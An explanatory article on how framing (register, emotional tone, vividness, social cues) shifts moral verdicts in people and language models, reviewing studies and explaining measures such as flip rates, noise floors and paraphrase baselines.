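# How Framing Changes the Moral Judgments of Language Models: Register, Emotional Tone, Vividness and Social Pressure

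## What it means for framing to change a moral verdict

A framing effect is a change in a judgment or choice caused by presenting the same facts differently. Psychologists have studied framing effects in people since the early 1980s, and more recent experiments have found them in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that blames one person in a quarrel may excuse that person when the same story is told in the third person, in a sadder tone, or with a remark about what the neighbours think.

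People already bring such quarrels to chatbots and ask who was in the right. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) point out in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that a model cannot go and find the missing context, so it judges the dilemma as presented. The person presenting it is often one of the parties, who picks the words, decides what to emphasize and may add that friends agree. If these choices change the answer, two people in the same conflict can get opposite advice, perhaps because one tells the story better. Researchers who test a model with a single wording of each question may likewise report a moral view that another wording would not reproduce.

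### Framing effects in people

The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which asked 152 people to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 and to choose between two programs. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 people read the same story with the programs described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, "400 people will die". Program D offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Program A is equivalent to C, and B to D, yet 72% of the first group chose the sure option, compared with 22% of the second.

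Tversky and Kahneman argued that the reversal occurs because the wording changes the point from which people measure outcomes. When the options state how many people will be "saved", readers tend to start from 600 deaths and count gains. Each additional life saved matters less to them than the last, so saving 200 people for certain feels better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, although the expected number is the same. When the options state how many will "die", readers tend to start from no deaths and count losses. Each additional death also matters less than the last, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-in-three chance of 600, and readers prefer the gamble.

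Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, applied the same contrast to moral dilemmas. In one of them, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch, which sends it onto a side track where it will kill one. Half of the participants read that throwing the switch would result in the death of the one, and the other half read that it would result in the five being saved. On a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), average agreement with throwing the switch was −0.78 (mild disapproval) under the "kill" wording and +0.65 (mild approval) under the "save" wording, though both groups had read that the choice was between five lives and one. A second study varied the order of the dilemmas. Order mattered in a series built from a single kind of dilemma but had no major effect in two other series.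 Overall, they concluded that the effects "were not always large nor did they always appear".

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) estimated the general size of these effects by pooling 109 articles with 49,564 participants, all comparing positive wordings such as "lives saved" with negative ones such as "lives lost". The average gap between the two groups was half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published record, and correcting for this cut the estimate to 0.22, a small effect. The original disease problem produced somewhat larger effects than the other scenarios (0.55 against 0.46), so it slightly overstates the typical effect.

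Expertise does not seem to protect people from framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave variants of the disease and trolley problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They told half of the participants to consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Wording and order shifted the philosophers' judgments as much as everyone else's, and the enforced reflection made no difference. Participants who were familiar with the problems, or who reported a stable opinion on them beforehand, were no less affected.

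Both classic studies asked people what they would choose or do. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, excludes them because choosing an action is a different task from judging whether it is right. Using only studies that asked for moral judgments, she estimates that about 80% of participants would have given the same answer under the other framing. In one of these studies, by Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 65% of readers found it permissible to throw the switch when the story put "you" at the lever, compared with 90% when it put "John" there.

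The other feature is that most of these experiments show each person only one version, because someone who has just read about lives saved would recognise the same problem reworded. Of the articles that McDonald and colleagues collected, 86 compared separate groups and only 19 gave both versions to the same people. Group comparisons cannot show whose mind the wording would have changed. If a new wording pushes ten people towards "wrong" and ten others towards "right", the totals don't change. McDonald and colleagues therefore reject the kind of inference behind the 80% figure, which uses a difference between groups to infer the chance that wording settled any one person's judgment. Language models largely remove this obstacle, because an experimenter can give the same model the second version in a fresh conversation, where it has no memory of the first. The new obstacle is that a model can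 answer the identical question differently on two occasions.

### How a language model arrives at a verdict

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The starting text is called the prompt. In a chatbot, the prompt usually combines a system message, where the company running the service writes standing instructions, with a user message, which the person types. Experimenters can put their instructions in either part, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried both.

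The software usually picks each token by sampling, which means choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged. Lower settings increasingly favour the likelier tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most probable one.

Suppose someone asks "Was I wrong?" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2. The odds of "yes" are four to one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.39. Log-odds of zero would mean an even split, and a negative number would mean that "no" is more likely. Sampling at a given temperature divides the log-odds by that temperature. At 0.4, the value in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiments, 1.39 becomes 3.47, and the model would answer "no" about one time in 33, compared with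 one time in five at temperature 1. A framing can also change the probabilities without changing the answer. If a sadder telling lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 0.6, the answer at temperature 0 is still "yes".

Researchers with access to a model's word probabilities can read its judgment directly, without sampling. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) does this with unfinished sentences such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". The score is the total probability of 14 approving next words ("acceptable", "right") minus that of 14 disapproving ones ("unacceptable", "wrong"). The result depends on the prompt's wording. When the sentence stopped at "is", without "morally", the small model Llama-3.2-1B put only 2 to 16% of its probability on any evaluative words. Adding two fixed introductory sentences raised that to 31 to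 63%.

Many models now write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. The verdict then depends on that reasoning, which varies between runs because of sampling. A single probability taken at the start of the answer doesn't capture this variation, so researchers run the same prompt several times and count how often each verdict appears.

A verdict is the label, choice or rating that a model gives for a case. The stance is the underlying judgment that readers take the verdict to express. A change in verdict does not necessarily mean that the stance has changed, because the verdict can also vary with random sampling or with the form of answer the prompt requests.

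### One case told five ways

A case consists of the facts of a moral situation, apart from how anyone describes them. A framing is any feature of how someone describes the case or asks about it that leaves those facts unchanged. The table shows one everyday case in five framings.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Neutral | I promised to look after my brother's dog for the weekend. On Friday my manager offered me an extra shift. I took it and told my brother I couldn't have the dog. He cancelled his trip. I think I was within my rights. Was I wrong? |
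| Clinical | I had promised to provide weekend care for a sibling's dog. On Friday my manager offered an additional shift. I accepted and notified the sibling that I was unavailable to provide care. The sibling cancelled the planned travel. My assessment is that I was within my rights. Was this conduct wrong? |
| Sad | It makes me sad to write this. I promised to look after my brother's dog for the weekend. On Friday my manager offered me an extra shift. With a heavy heart I took it and told my brother I couldn't have the dog. Sadly, he cancelled his trip. I think I was within my rights. Was I wrong? |
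| Vivid | I promised to look after my brother's dog, a wiry brown terrier, for the weekend. On Friday, over the hiss of the coffee machine, my manager offered me an extra shift. I took it and rang my brother to tell him I couldn't have the dog, whose claws I could hear clicking on the kitchen tiles. He cancelled his trip and slid a blue suitcase back under the bed. I think I was within my rights. Was I wrong? |
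| Social cue | I promised to look after my brother's dog for the weekend. On Friday my manager offered me an extra shift. I took it and told my brother I couldn't have the dog. He cancelled his trip. I think I was within my rights, and everyone I asked agrees with me. Was I wrong? |

The clinical version changes the register, the kind of language suited to a particular setting. The sad version changes the valence, whether the emotion in the text is positive or negative. Vividness is how concrete, sensory and immediate the description is. The last version adds a social cue, a statement of what other people think, given without further reasons. All five versions include the narrator's own opinion, so the social cue adds only the agreement of others.

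It is hard to rewrite a case without changing its facts. The clinical version keeps the word "promised" because "arranged" would have weakened the obligation. If the suitcase had been half-packed, readers would have learned that the brother was about to leave, which makes the late cancellation worse. Even so, the vivid version is about 70% longer than the neutral one, and the sad version reveals that the narrator has regrets, which some readers will think relevant to blame. Readers can often dispute whether a given difference should matter, and *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues that different answers to two paraphrases are not evidence of failure if a reader could legitimately interpret the paraphrases differently.

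Researchers who need thousands of rewrites usually have another language model produce them and then check a sample. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two human reviewers checked 100 of its rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict and that 94 passed all five checks. The other six had small faults, such as an awkwardly placed sentence or a shift in tone, though in a study of framing a shift in tone could itself affect the verdict.

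### Where the cases come from

Five collections supply many of the cases in these experiments:

- r/AmItheAsshole is a forum on the website Reddit where people describe a conflict from their own lives, and other users vote on whether the narrator, the other party, both, or nobody was at fault, or ask for more information.
- MoralChoice, which Nino Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023, consists of short hypothetical situations with two possible actions, some with an obvious answer and some without.
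- ETHICS is a set of brief scenarios with human labels, covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral intuitions.
- Social-Chem-101 pairs everyday situations with rules of thumb that crowd workers wrote about them, such as "it is rude to interrupt".
- Norm Bank is a very large compilation of everyday moral judgments that draws on several earlier collections, including ETHICS and Social-Chem-101.

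Because of this overlap, similar results on Norm Bank and ETHICS are weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. The Reddit posts are the closest to what users type into a chatbot, since the narrator is a party to the conflict and wants a ruling. However, a model's training data may include both the post and the forum's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried to limit this risk by taking their 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025. Some experiments use more than one source. For example, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses both Norm Bank and the Reddit forum.

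Models are replaced faster than the collections used to test them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all of which newer models have since replaced. Most published experiments on framing also used models that have been replaced, so a result means little without the names of the models tested. Even models of similar age can differ sharply. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) examines how models allocate medical care between patients after receiving new information about wealth, race or caregiving, in either neutral or morally charged language. With charged wording, GPT-5-mini changed its choice nearly every time. GPT-5.2 changed its choice about twice as often with charged wording as with neutral wording when the information concerned wealth, but hardly more often when it concerned caregiving. The pattern was closer to the reverse in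 DeepSeek V4 Flash, where charged wording made little difference for wealth and a larger one for race and caregiving.

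## Which features of a moral question should not matter

A model that changes its verdict when the wording changes has made a mistake only if the wording deserved no weight. The argument that it did make a mistake has three premises:

1. A verdict should depend only on the morally relevant features of a case.
2. The feature that the new framing changes is not morally relevant.
3. The two versions differ in that feature and in nothing else.

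If all three premises hold, the two verdicts should match. When a model calls the broken promise about the dog "wrong" in the neutral version and "not wrong" in the clinical one, at least one answer is mistaken. Researchers can conclude this without knowing the correct verdict, which makes framing tests attractive in ethics, where they seldom have an answer key. For some cues, however, at least one premise is false or open to dispute.

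### Features that matter in one case and not in another

Moral particularism is the view that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and count against it, or not at all, in another. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, points out that the pleasure an act gives is usually a reason for doing it, but a crowd's pleasure at a public execution makes the execution worse. Similarly, borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. Particularists argue that adding exceptions to a general rule ("pleasure counts in favour, unless it is pleasure in suffering") does not save it, because the exceptions never run out and anyone who can recognise a new one is already relying on judgment about the case.

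Particularists can still accept that a verdict should depend only on the features relevant to the case at hand, but they reject any fixed list of features that never matter. Framing experiments often use such lists. To change one trivial detail in each post, van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the rewriting model examples such as décor, weather, time of day and minor hobbies. Rain is irrelevant to a quarrel over a wedding invitation, but not to one over a child left waiting at a bus stop. Moving an event from morning to evening could change who is at fault in a dispute about drum practice. Their prompt also prohibited changes to anything that could affect moral judgment, which should have prevented most such problems. But the rewriting model then has to decide what is relevant in each post, which is part of the ability being tested.

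Relevance is also a matter of degree. The instructions in *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models revise their beliefs as evidence accumulates, set a scale for the weight of each detail in a dilemma, from 1 (minor) to 5 (decisive). They give "It was a twenty-minute drive" as an example of a 2, meaning useful background that would not change the verdict on its own. Even a detail with so little weight could legitimately change the verdict in an otherwise evenly balanced case. A changed verdict is therefore weaker evidence of error in a close case than in a clear one.

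### Cues that carry evidence

A feature with no moral weight of its own can still be evidence of something that has it. Regret after the event cannot change whether it was wrong to break the promise about the dog, but it may be evidence that the narrator took the promise seriously or did not foresee the cancelled trip. Such evidence about character seems more relevant to the Reddit labels, which are about a person, than to the question "Was this wrong?", which is about an act. In some experiments, remorse raises a model's rating of how acceptable an act was. This is easier to defend when the text leaves the person's intentions unclear. The *BayesBench* scale gives "I feel guilty about it, but the muffins would be thrown out anyway" as an example of a 3, a relevant detail, but the sentence also includes a fact about waste, which might justify the grade by itself.

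Other people's agreement can be evidence too. Suppose a friend who hears the story sides with the narrator 80% of the time when the narrator is right and 40% of the time when the narrator is wrong. The friend's agreement then doubles the odds that the narrator is right, adding 0.69 to the log-odds. If five such friends judged independently and all agreed, the odds would be multiplied by 32. But a friend who would have agreed whatever happened provides no evidence, and five friends who heard the same one-sided account provide little more than one. "Everyone I asked agrees with me" leaves out how many people the narrator asked and what they heard. Other people's views also matter more for some norms than for others, since common expectations partly determine how much one ought to tip but not whether cruelty is wrong.

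Researchers can test whether a cue works as evidence by stating outright the fact it points to. If a prompt already says that the harm was deliberate, for example, an apology adds no information about intention, so it should no longer affect the judgment of the act. If the cue still shifts the model's verdict by the same amount, its effect cannot be defended as a response to evidence.

### What a choice of words tells the listener

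Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that two versions can differ in more than one feature even when they are logically equivalent, as "half full" and "half empty" are. They require "information equivalence", which holds when a listener can infer nothing relevant to their choice from which wording the speaker used. Speakers rarely choose their wording at random. They are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before, so a listener can infer something about the cup's history from the phrase.

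Wording can also convey the speaker's opinion. In an older experiment, people playing research managers gave a team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. To test whether this was reasonable, Sher and McKenzie reversed the task. They described either an impressive or an unimpressive team and asked participants to report its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to report the number of successes when the team was impressive. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think the speaker rates the team highly.

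McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, also checked whether people see such responses as errors. They described a doctor who could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Slightly more than half of the participants said the patient should take the doctor's wording into account, and reading arguments on either side made no significant difference.

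McKenzie and colleagues say nobody has established this defence for the disease problem, where each version describes both programs with the same word ("saved" or "die"). The wording would have to convey something that favours the sure program over the gamble, and it is unclear what that would be. The defence also assumes a cooperative speaker. Leong and Lim (2018) found that when speaker and listener were competing, speakers stopped choosing words in the informative way, and listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different wordings.

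Demaree-Cotton doubts that replacing a named stranger, such as "Jim", with "you" is morally irrelevant, because readers know much about their own motives and abilities and nothing about Jim's. In a study she reviews, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich asked whether someone would be obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. Among people without philosophical training, 19% said yes when the story was about "you" and 53% when it was about "Jim". Among philosophers, 36% said yes for "you" and 9% for "Jim". This complicates Demaree-Cotton's explanation, because if the change simply supplied a relevant fact, it would be odd for it to move the two groups in opposite directions, although each reader does infer different facts about themselves.

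In most experiments on language models, the researchers assign the wording, so it is not evidence about the case. The model has no information about this, and it was trained on text whose writers mostly chose their words for a reason. Changing its judgment in response to wording could therefore be a mistake in the experiment but a useful habit elsewhere. However, people who ask a chatbot to judge a conflict are often involved in it, which is closer to Leong and Lim's competitive condition. The user's favourable wording is then mostly evidence of what the user wants to hear.

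Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise benchmarks for relying on scenarios whose moral features have already been picked out. An appendix describes how scenario writers cut incidental details, use loaded verbs such as "steal", and end with a forced choice. Readers expect a speaker to mention only what is relevant, so they assume that whatever remains in such a tidy story matters. A blue suitcase added to a three-sentence dilemma may therefore seem significant, whereas the same suitcase in a rambling Reddit post probably would not.

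Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if there is one right answer. McKenzie and colleagues use Sartre's example of a student torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. If the student's values do not rank one option above the other, choosing differently under different descriptions need not be a mistake. This could excuse a model that has to pick A or B, but not one that calls staying "right" under one description and "wrong" under another, since the student's values support neither verdict.

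### Whether framing effects make human moral judgment unreliable

Philosophers have debated a version of this question about people. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without any inference. As Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument, a moral intuition needs support from other beliefs if it was formed in unreliable circumstances and we ought to know this. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that intuitions subject to framing effects are unreliable, and that experiments show such effects in many circumstances. He concludes that because we ought to know this, moral intuitions in those circumstances need independent support.

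Demaree-Cotton accepts that unreliable intuitions need support, but argues that framing makes an intuition unreliable only if it is likely to determine what a person believes. Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that a belief with a 45% chance of error is not justified. Demaree-Cotton estimates that changing the frame would alter only about 20% of judgments, and only four of the 30 significant results imply a figure above 30%. She also expects weaker effects in everyday cases, because most of the experiments used strange dilemmas on which people hold no firm opinion.

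A calculation supports her on this point. If a share *f* of cases receive contradictory verdicts under two equivalent framings, at least one verdict in each contradictory pair is wrong, so at least *f*/2 of all the verdicts are wrong. If *f* is 20%, for example, at least 10% of the verdicts are wrong. Framing would have to reverse the verdict in 90% of cases to establish an error rate of 45% from contradictions alone. The actual error rate could be higher than *f*/2, because a verdict can stay the same under both framings and still be wrong.

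McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, think the effects are large enough to matter. Their meta-analysis found an average gap of half a standard deviation, or 0.22 standard deviations after correction. If opinions follow a bell curve, the first gap would turn an even split into roughly 69 to 31, and the second would turn it into 59 to 41. These shifts of 9 to 19 percentage points are not far from Demaree-Cotton's 20, although most of her studies varied the order of cases and theirs varied the wording. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much unreliability is acceptable. McDonald and colleagues argue that this depends on the stakes, since moral mistakes can break up families and friendships.

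*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that even if framing rarely changes which intuition people have, it changes how strong the intuition is, and that this is a problem in itself. For a language model, the equivalent is a change in log-odds that leaves the verdict the same. Demaree-Cotton also acknowledges, against her own position, that real situations may contain several framings at once. If each of three framings independently had a 20% chance of changing a judgment, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. She knew of no research on whether framings combine in this way. The question matters in practice for chatbots because a Reddit post has a register, a tone, some vivid details and often a report of what friends think.

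### Changes that may rightly alter a verdict

Some changes to a story plausibly should affect the verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested three kinds in 22 models. They started from the ambiguous dilemmas in MoralChoice, each of which offers one action that breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill", and one that keeps it. GPT-4o wrote the variations and the researchers reviewed them. The resulting dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 base scenarios:

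- 269 consequentialist variations, which spell out the benefit of breaking the rule, for example "to prevent greater loss of life".
- 138 emotional variations, which describe the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, for example "terrified screams".
- 178 relational variations, which replace a stranger with someone close, so that "hostages" might become "your family".

Each model answered every scenario 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the two actions, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the base scenarios, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. Adding a variation moved nearly all of them towards breaking it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that kept the rules firmly at first moved about as much as the others. The shifts were smaller in newer OpenAI and Anthropic models than in older ones, but larger in newer open models such as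 Llama and DeepSeek.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, showing each person one version of each. People's answers shifted most when the variation involved someone close (12.2 points), then when it was emotional (10.5), and least when it spelled out consequences (8.3). This ranking is tentative because there were few scenarios and the gaps were small. Most models responded most strongly to consequences. A model's agreement with people on the base scenarios was a poor predictor of whether it would shift where they did. GPT-4o-Mini matched the human answer in 65% of the base scenarios and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B in only 35%, but OpenHermes's shifts tracked human shifts more closely for both the emotional variations and those that spelled out consequences.

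It is hard to say how much of this movement is justified. Replacing a stranger with a family member changes the facts, not just the framing, and people disagree about how far family ties excuse breaking a rule. Spelling out a benefit may add a fact or merely emphasise one that was already obvious. Screams may show how bad the suffering is, or only make it more vivid. Human responses can't settle the matter, because people are subject to framing effects too. Sauter and Schirmer show that adjusting a model's internal activations can raise or lower its sensitivity, but they call how sensitive it should be an open question. They acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes. Since every variation was meant to favour breaking the rule, part of the shift could be a general response to extra text on one side.

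### Planting irrelevant details on purpose

Other researchers have added irrelevant details to moral questions. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compared six models with ordinary people and philosophers, using paid judges who read pairs of answers but did not choose between verdicts. On 12 standard dilemmas, four of the models identified the morally relevant features better than ordinary people did. On 12 new stories, which had no loaded language and scattered the relevant features among irrelevant ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than ordinary people. Claude had the largest gap. Judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time, though the human answers were the best of several for each story. Philosophers did no better than anyone else. The new stories differed from the standard dilemmas in several ways, so the irrelevant details may not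 be the only cause of the models' worse results.

Some of the same researchers later reached a more favourable conclusion about newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) built MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases covering harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity in settings from private life to public institutions. They added three kinds of irrelevant material: short emotional stories before the case, extra details within it, and unrelated earlier conversations. A stronger version of the extra details used features that could matter morally in other circumstances but not in this one, which addresses the particularist's point. Two experts reviewed 30 of these cases and agreed almost entirely that the additions were irrelevant.

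Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the additions. The researchers used a separate model to convert each feature into a vector representing its meaning, matched it with its closest counterpart in the other list, and averaged the similarity scores, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The number of features changed significantly for most combinations of model and added material, but their content seemed to stay much the same. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored at the level of unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

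It may still miss smaller failures. If nine features match at 0.86 and the model adds one irrelevant feature that matches at 0.60, the average falls only to 0.83. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues accept that changes in the number of features could reflect moral shifts that their measure is too coarse to detect. They also did not ask for verdicts, and a model could list the same features but weigh them differently.

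The emotional stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, which did measure verdicts. Placing one of these stories before an ambiguous dilemma changed the probability of choosing a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, counting shifts in either direction. The models were GPT-4.1 and three with only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and they had to answer in at most three tokens. The models in MORPH-1K were newer and ran at high reasoning effort. Any of these differences might explain the contrast, or irrelevant material might change the verdict without changing the list of reasons.

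### A working sort of cues

The objections apply to different cues, so the standard for judging a shift depends on the cue that caused it. For an irrelevant cue, any shift beyond random variation is an error. An evidential cue may shift the verdict, but only in the direction the evidence supports and only as far as it supports. For a disputed cue, researchers can report the size of the shift, but they need a moral argument to call it an error.

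| Cue | Working class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated story or earlier conversation | Irrelevant | It has no connection with the case. |
| Weather, décor, colours | Usually irrelevant | Some cases make them matter, so someone has to check each one. |
| Clinical or formal register | Irrelevant if the facts are the same | A narrator's own choice of register may reveal an attitude. |
| Remorse | Evidential | It can indicate character or intention, but adds little once the text states these. |
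| Agreement of friends | Evidential, often weak | They may have heard only one side. |
| "Saved" or "die" for the same outcome | Disputed | The wording may convey the speaker's view, but nobody has shown that this justifies the shift in the disease problem. |
| "You" or a named stranger | Disputed | Readers know more about themselves than about the stranger. |
| Vivid description of suffering | Disputed | It may show how severe the harm is or only make it more noticeable. |
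| Family member in place of a stranger | Disputed, and not a framing | It changes the facts, and people disagree about how much family ties should count. |

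## Separating a change of judgment from noise and answer format

Random sampling and the form of the question can both change a model's verdict, so a different verdict does not by itself show a different judgment. Researchers can check for the effect of sampling by rerunning identical prompts, and for the effect of form by changing the question while keeping the story the same. Both checks require a measure of how much the verdicts changed.

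### Measures of a shift

The table gives invented results for six cases, each in a neutral and a sad version. The verdict is whichever answer is more likely.

| Case | Probability of "wrong", neutral | Probability of "wrong", sad | Verdict | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a promise to look after a dog | 0.80 | 0.60 | wrong → wrong | −0.20 | −0.98 |
| Read a partner's messages | 0.60 | 0.40 | wrong → not wrong | −0.20 | −0.81 |
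| Missed a friend's wedding | 0.40 | 0.60 | not wrong → wrong | +0.20 | +0.81 |
| Refused to lend a sister money | 0.30 | 0.60 | not wrong → wrong | +0.30 | +1.25 |
| Repeated a friend's secret | 0.70 | 0.45 | wrong → not wrong | −0.25 | −1.05 |
| Left a party early | 0.05 | 0.20 | not wrong → not wrong | +0.15 | +1.56 |

The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes, here four out of six, or 67%. The signed shift is the average change in a chosen direction, here towards "wrong". It is zero because the sad version makes the model's judgments harsher in three cases and more lenient in the other three, by the same total amount. A researcher who reported only the signed shift would miss the four changed verdicts and find no effect of sadness.

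The mean absolute shift averages the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction. In the table it is 0.22, or 22 percentage points. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* uses this kind of measure when it reports that unrelated emotional stories produced shifts of 10 to 21 points. A researcher needs the signed shift to find out whether sadness favours narrators in general, but the flip rate is more useful for finding out whether one person's verdict would change if the story were retold. Chance variation tends to cancel out of the signed shift but inflates the other two measures, so those two mean little without a baseline.

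Log-odds help to compare cases that start from different probabilities. Leaving the party early has the smallest change in probability in the table but the largest change in log-odds, because the odds of "wrong" rose from 1 to 19 to 1 to 4. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. A framing that shifted the log-odds equally in every case would therefore seem to matter mostly in close cases if its effect were measured in probability. If a researcher estimates log-odds from repeated answers alone and all the answers agree, the estimate is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the count of each verdict, so that ten "wrong" verdicts out of ten give log-odds of 3.04.

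Some framings come in pairs that push in opposite directions, such as friends who agree with the narrator and friends who disagree. Suppose the neutral version of a case has a 0.60 probability of "wrong":

| Added sentence | Probability of "wrong" | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| "Everyone I asked says I was wrong" | 0.80 | +0.98 |
| "Everyone I asked agrees with me" | 0.50 | −0.41 |

Both sentences move the verdict toward the friends' opinion, but the critical one moves it further, which is an asymmetry. Half the difference between the two shifts, 0.69, measures the effect of the friends' opinion. Half their sum, 0.29, measures the effect the sentences share, perhaps a tendency to judge more harshly whenever other people are mentioned. If "Everyone I asked agrees with me" had raised the probability to 0.70, it would have backfired, meaning that it moved the verdict away from the friends'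 opinion. Without the neutral version, a researcher would know that the two sentences lead to different answers but not which one had changed the verdict, and so could not detect asymmetry or backfire.

### Noise floors and paraphrase baselines

The noise floor is how often a verdict changes when the identical prompt runs again. Its value depends on what the researcher compares. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict on a case with probability *p*, and separate runs are independent. Three runs all agree with probability *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³, so at least one differs from the others with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*).

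| Comparison | Chance of a difference | If *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One new run against the usual verdict | 1 − *p* | 10% |
| One run against another | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | 18% |
| Any disagreement among three runs | 3*p*(1 − *p*) | 27% |

Dividing the last figure by the first gives 3*p*, so a floor based on three runs can be up to three times as high as one based on a single new run. Suppose a researcher runs the neutral version three times and finds disagreement in 27% of cases, then runs the sad version once and finds that it differs from the majority neutral verdict in 20% of cases. That 20% should be compared with how often one new neutral run would differ from the same majority verdict, which is about 12%. This is slightly above the 10% chance that a run differs from the usual verdict, because the majority of three runs is occasionally not the usual verdict. Comparing the 20% with the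 27% would wrongly suggest that the framing changed fewer verdicts than chance would. The opposite mistake is to count a flip whenever any of three sad runs differs from the usual verdict, but use the single-run floor of 10%. Even if sadness had no effect, the flip rate would then be 27%, which would look like a large effect. The floor should therefore use the same cases, temperature, number of runs and counting rule as the flip rate.

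Even with the right floor, single runs can easily miss a shift. Let *p* and *q* now stand for the probability of "wrong" in two versions of a case. The flip rate, which is the probability that one run of each version gives different verdicts, is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Repeating the first version gives a floor of 2*p*(1 − *p*), and repeating the second gives 2*q*(1 − *q*). The flip rate exceeds the average of these floors by (*p* − *q*)². For the promise about the dog, where the probability fell from 0.80 to 0.60, the flip rate would be 44% and the average floor 40%, so a shift of 20 percentage points would add only four points to the flip rate. Across all six invented cases, single runs would give a flip rate of 46% against a floor of 41%, although the more likely verdict changed in four of them. Running each version many times and comparing how often it gives each verdict measures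 the shift directly.

Noise floors vary a great deal between models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) sent identical prompts to three models on two occasions, days or weeks apart, at temperature 1 and with reasoning switched off. The answers matched 98.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A flip rate of 10% would therefore be well above the noise for Sonnet 4.5 but below it for Luna. Luna's average stance across all the dilemmas hardly changed between the two occasions, even though 14.4% of its individual answers changed.

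The averages are not always stable either. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeatedly asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. The model said "yes" 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% of the time nine days later, although the prompt, the settings and the dated version of the model were identical. The rates were steady within each session, so rerunning the prompt the same afternoon would not have revealed the change. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had altered its safety filters, which operate outside the model, but could not confirm it. Researchers who run neutral versions one week and framed versions the next could mistake such a change for a framing effect, which they can prevent by mixing the two in the same session.

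Any rewrite changes words, sentence length and rhythm, even if it adds no framing. The paraphrase baseline is the share of verdicts that flip when a scenario is reworded with no intended change in framing. If a sad rewrite flips 20% of verdicts and a plain paraphrase flips 15%, the sadness accounts for only about five percentage points. The baseline already includes random variation between runs, so subtracting the noise floor as well would remove that variation twice. If the paraphrases accidentally add framing, the baseline will be too high and the effect of sadness will look too small.

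Huang's results suggest that this baseline matters more than the noise floor. Huang asked models to rate how acceptable an action was, varying the scale, the wording and which end of the scale meant "acceptable". For the typical model and setting, random variation between runs accounted for about 10% of the differences between these equivalent forms, and the forms themselves accounted for the rest.

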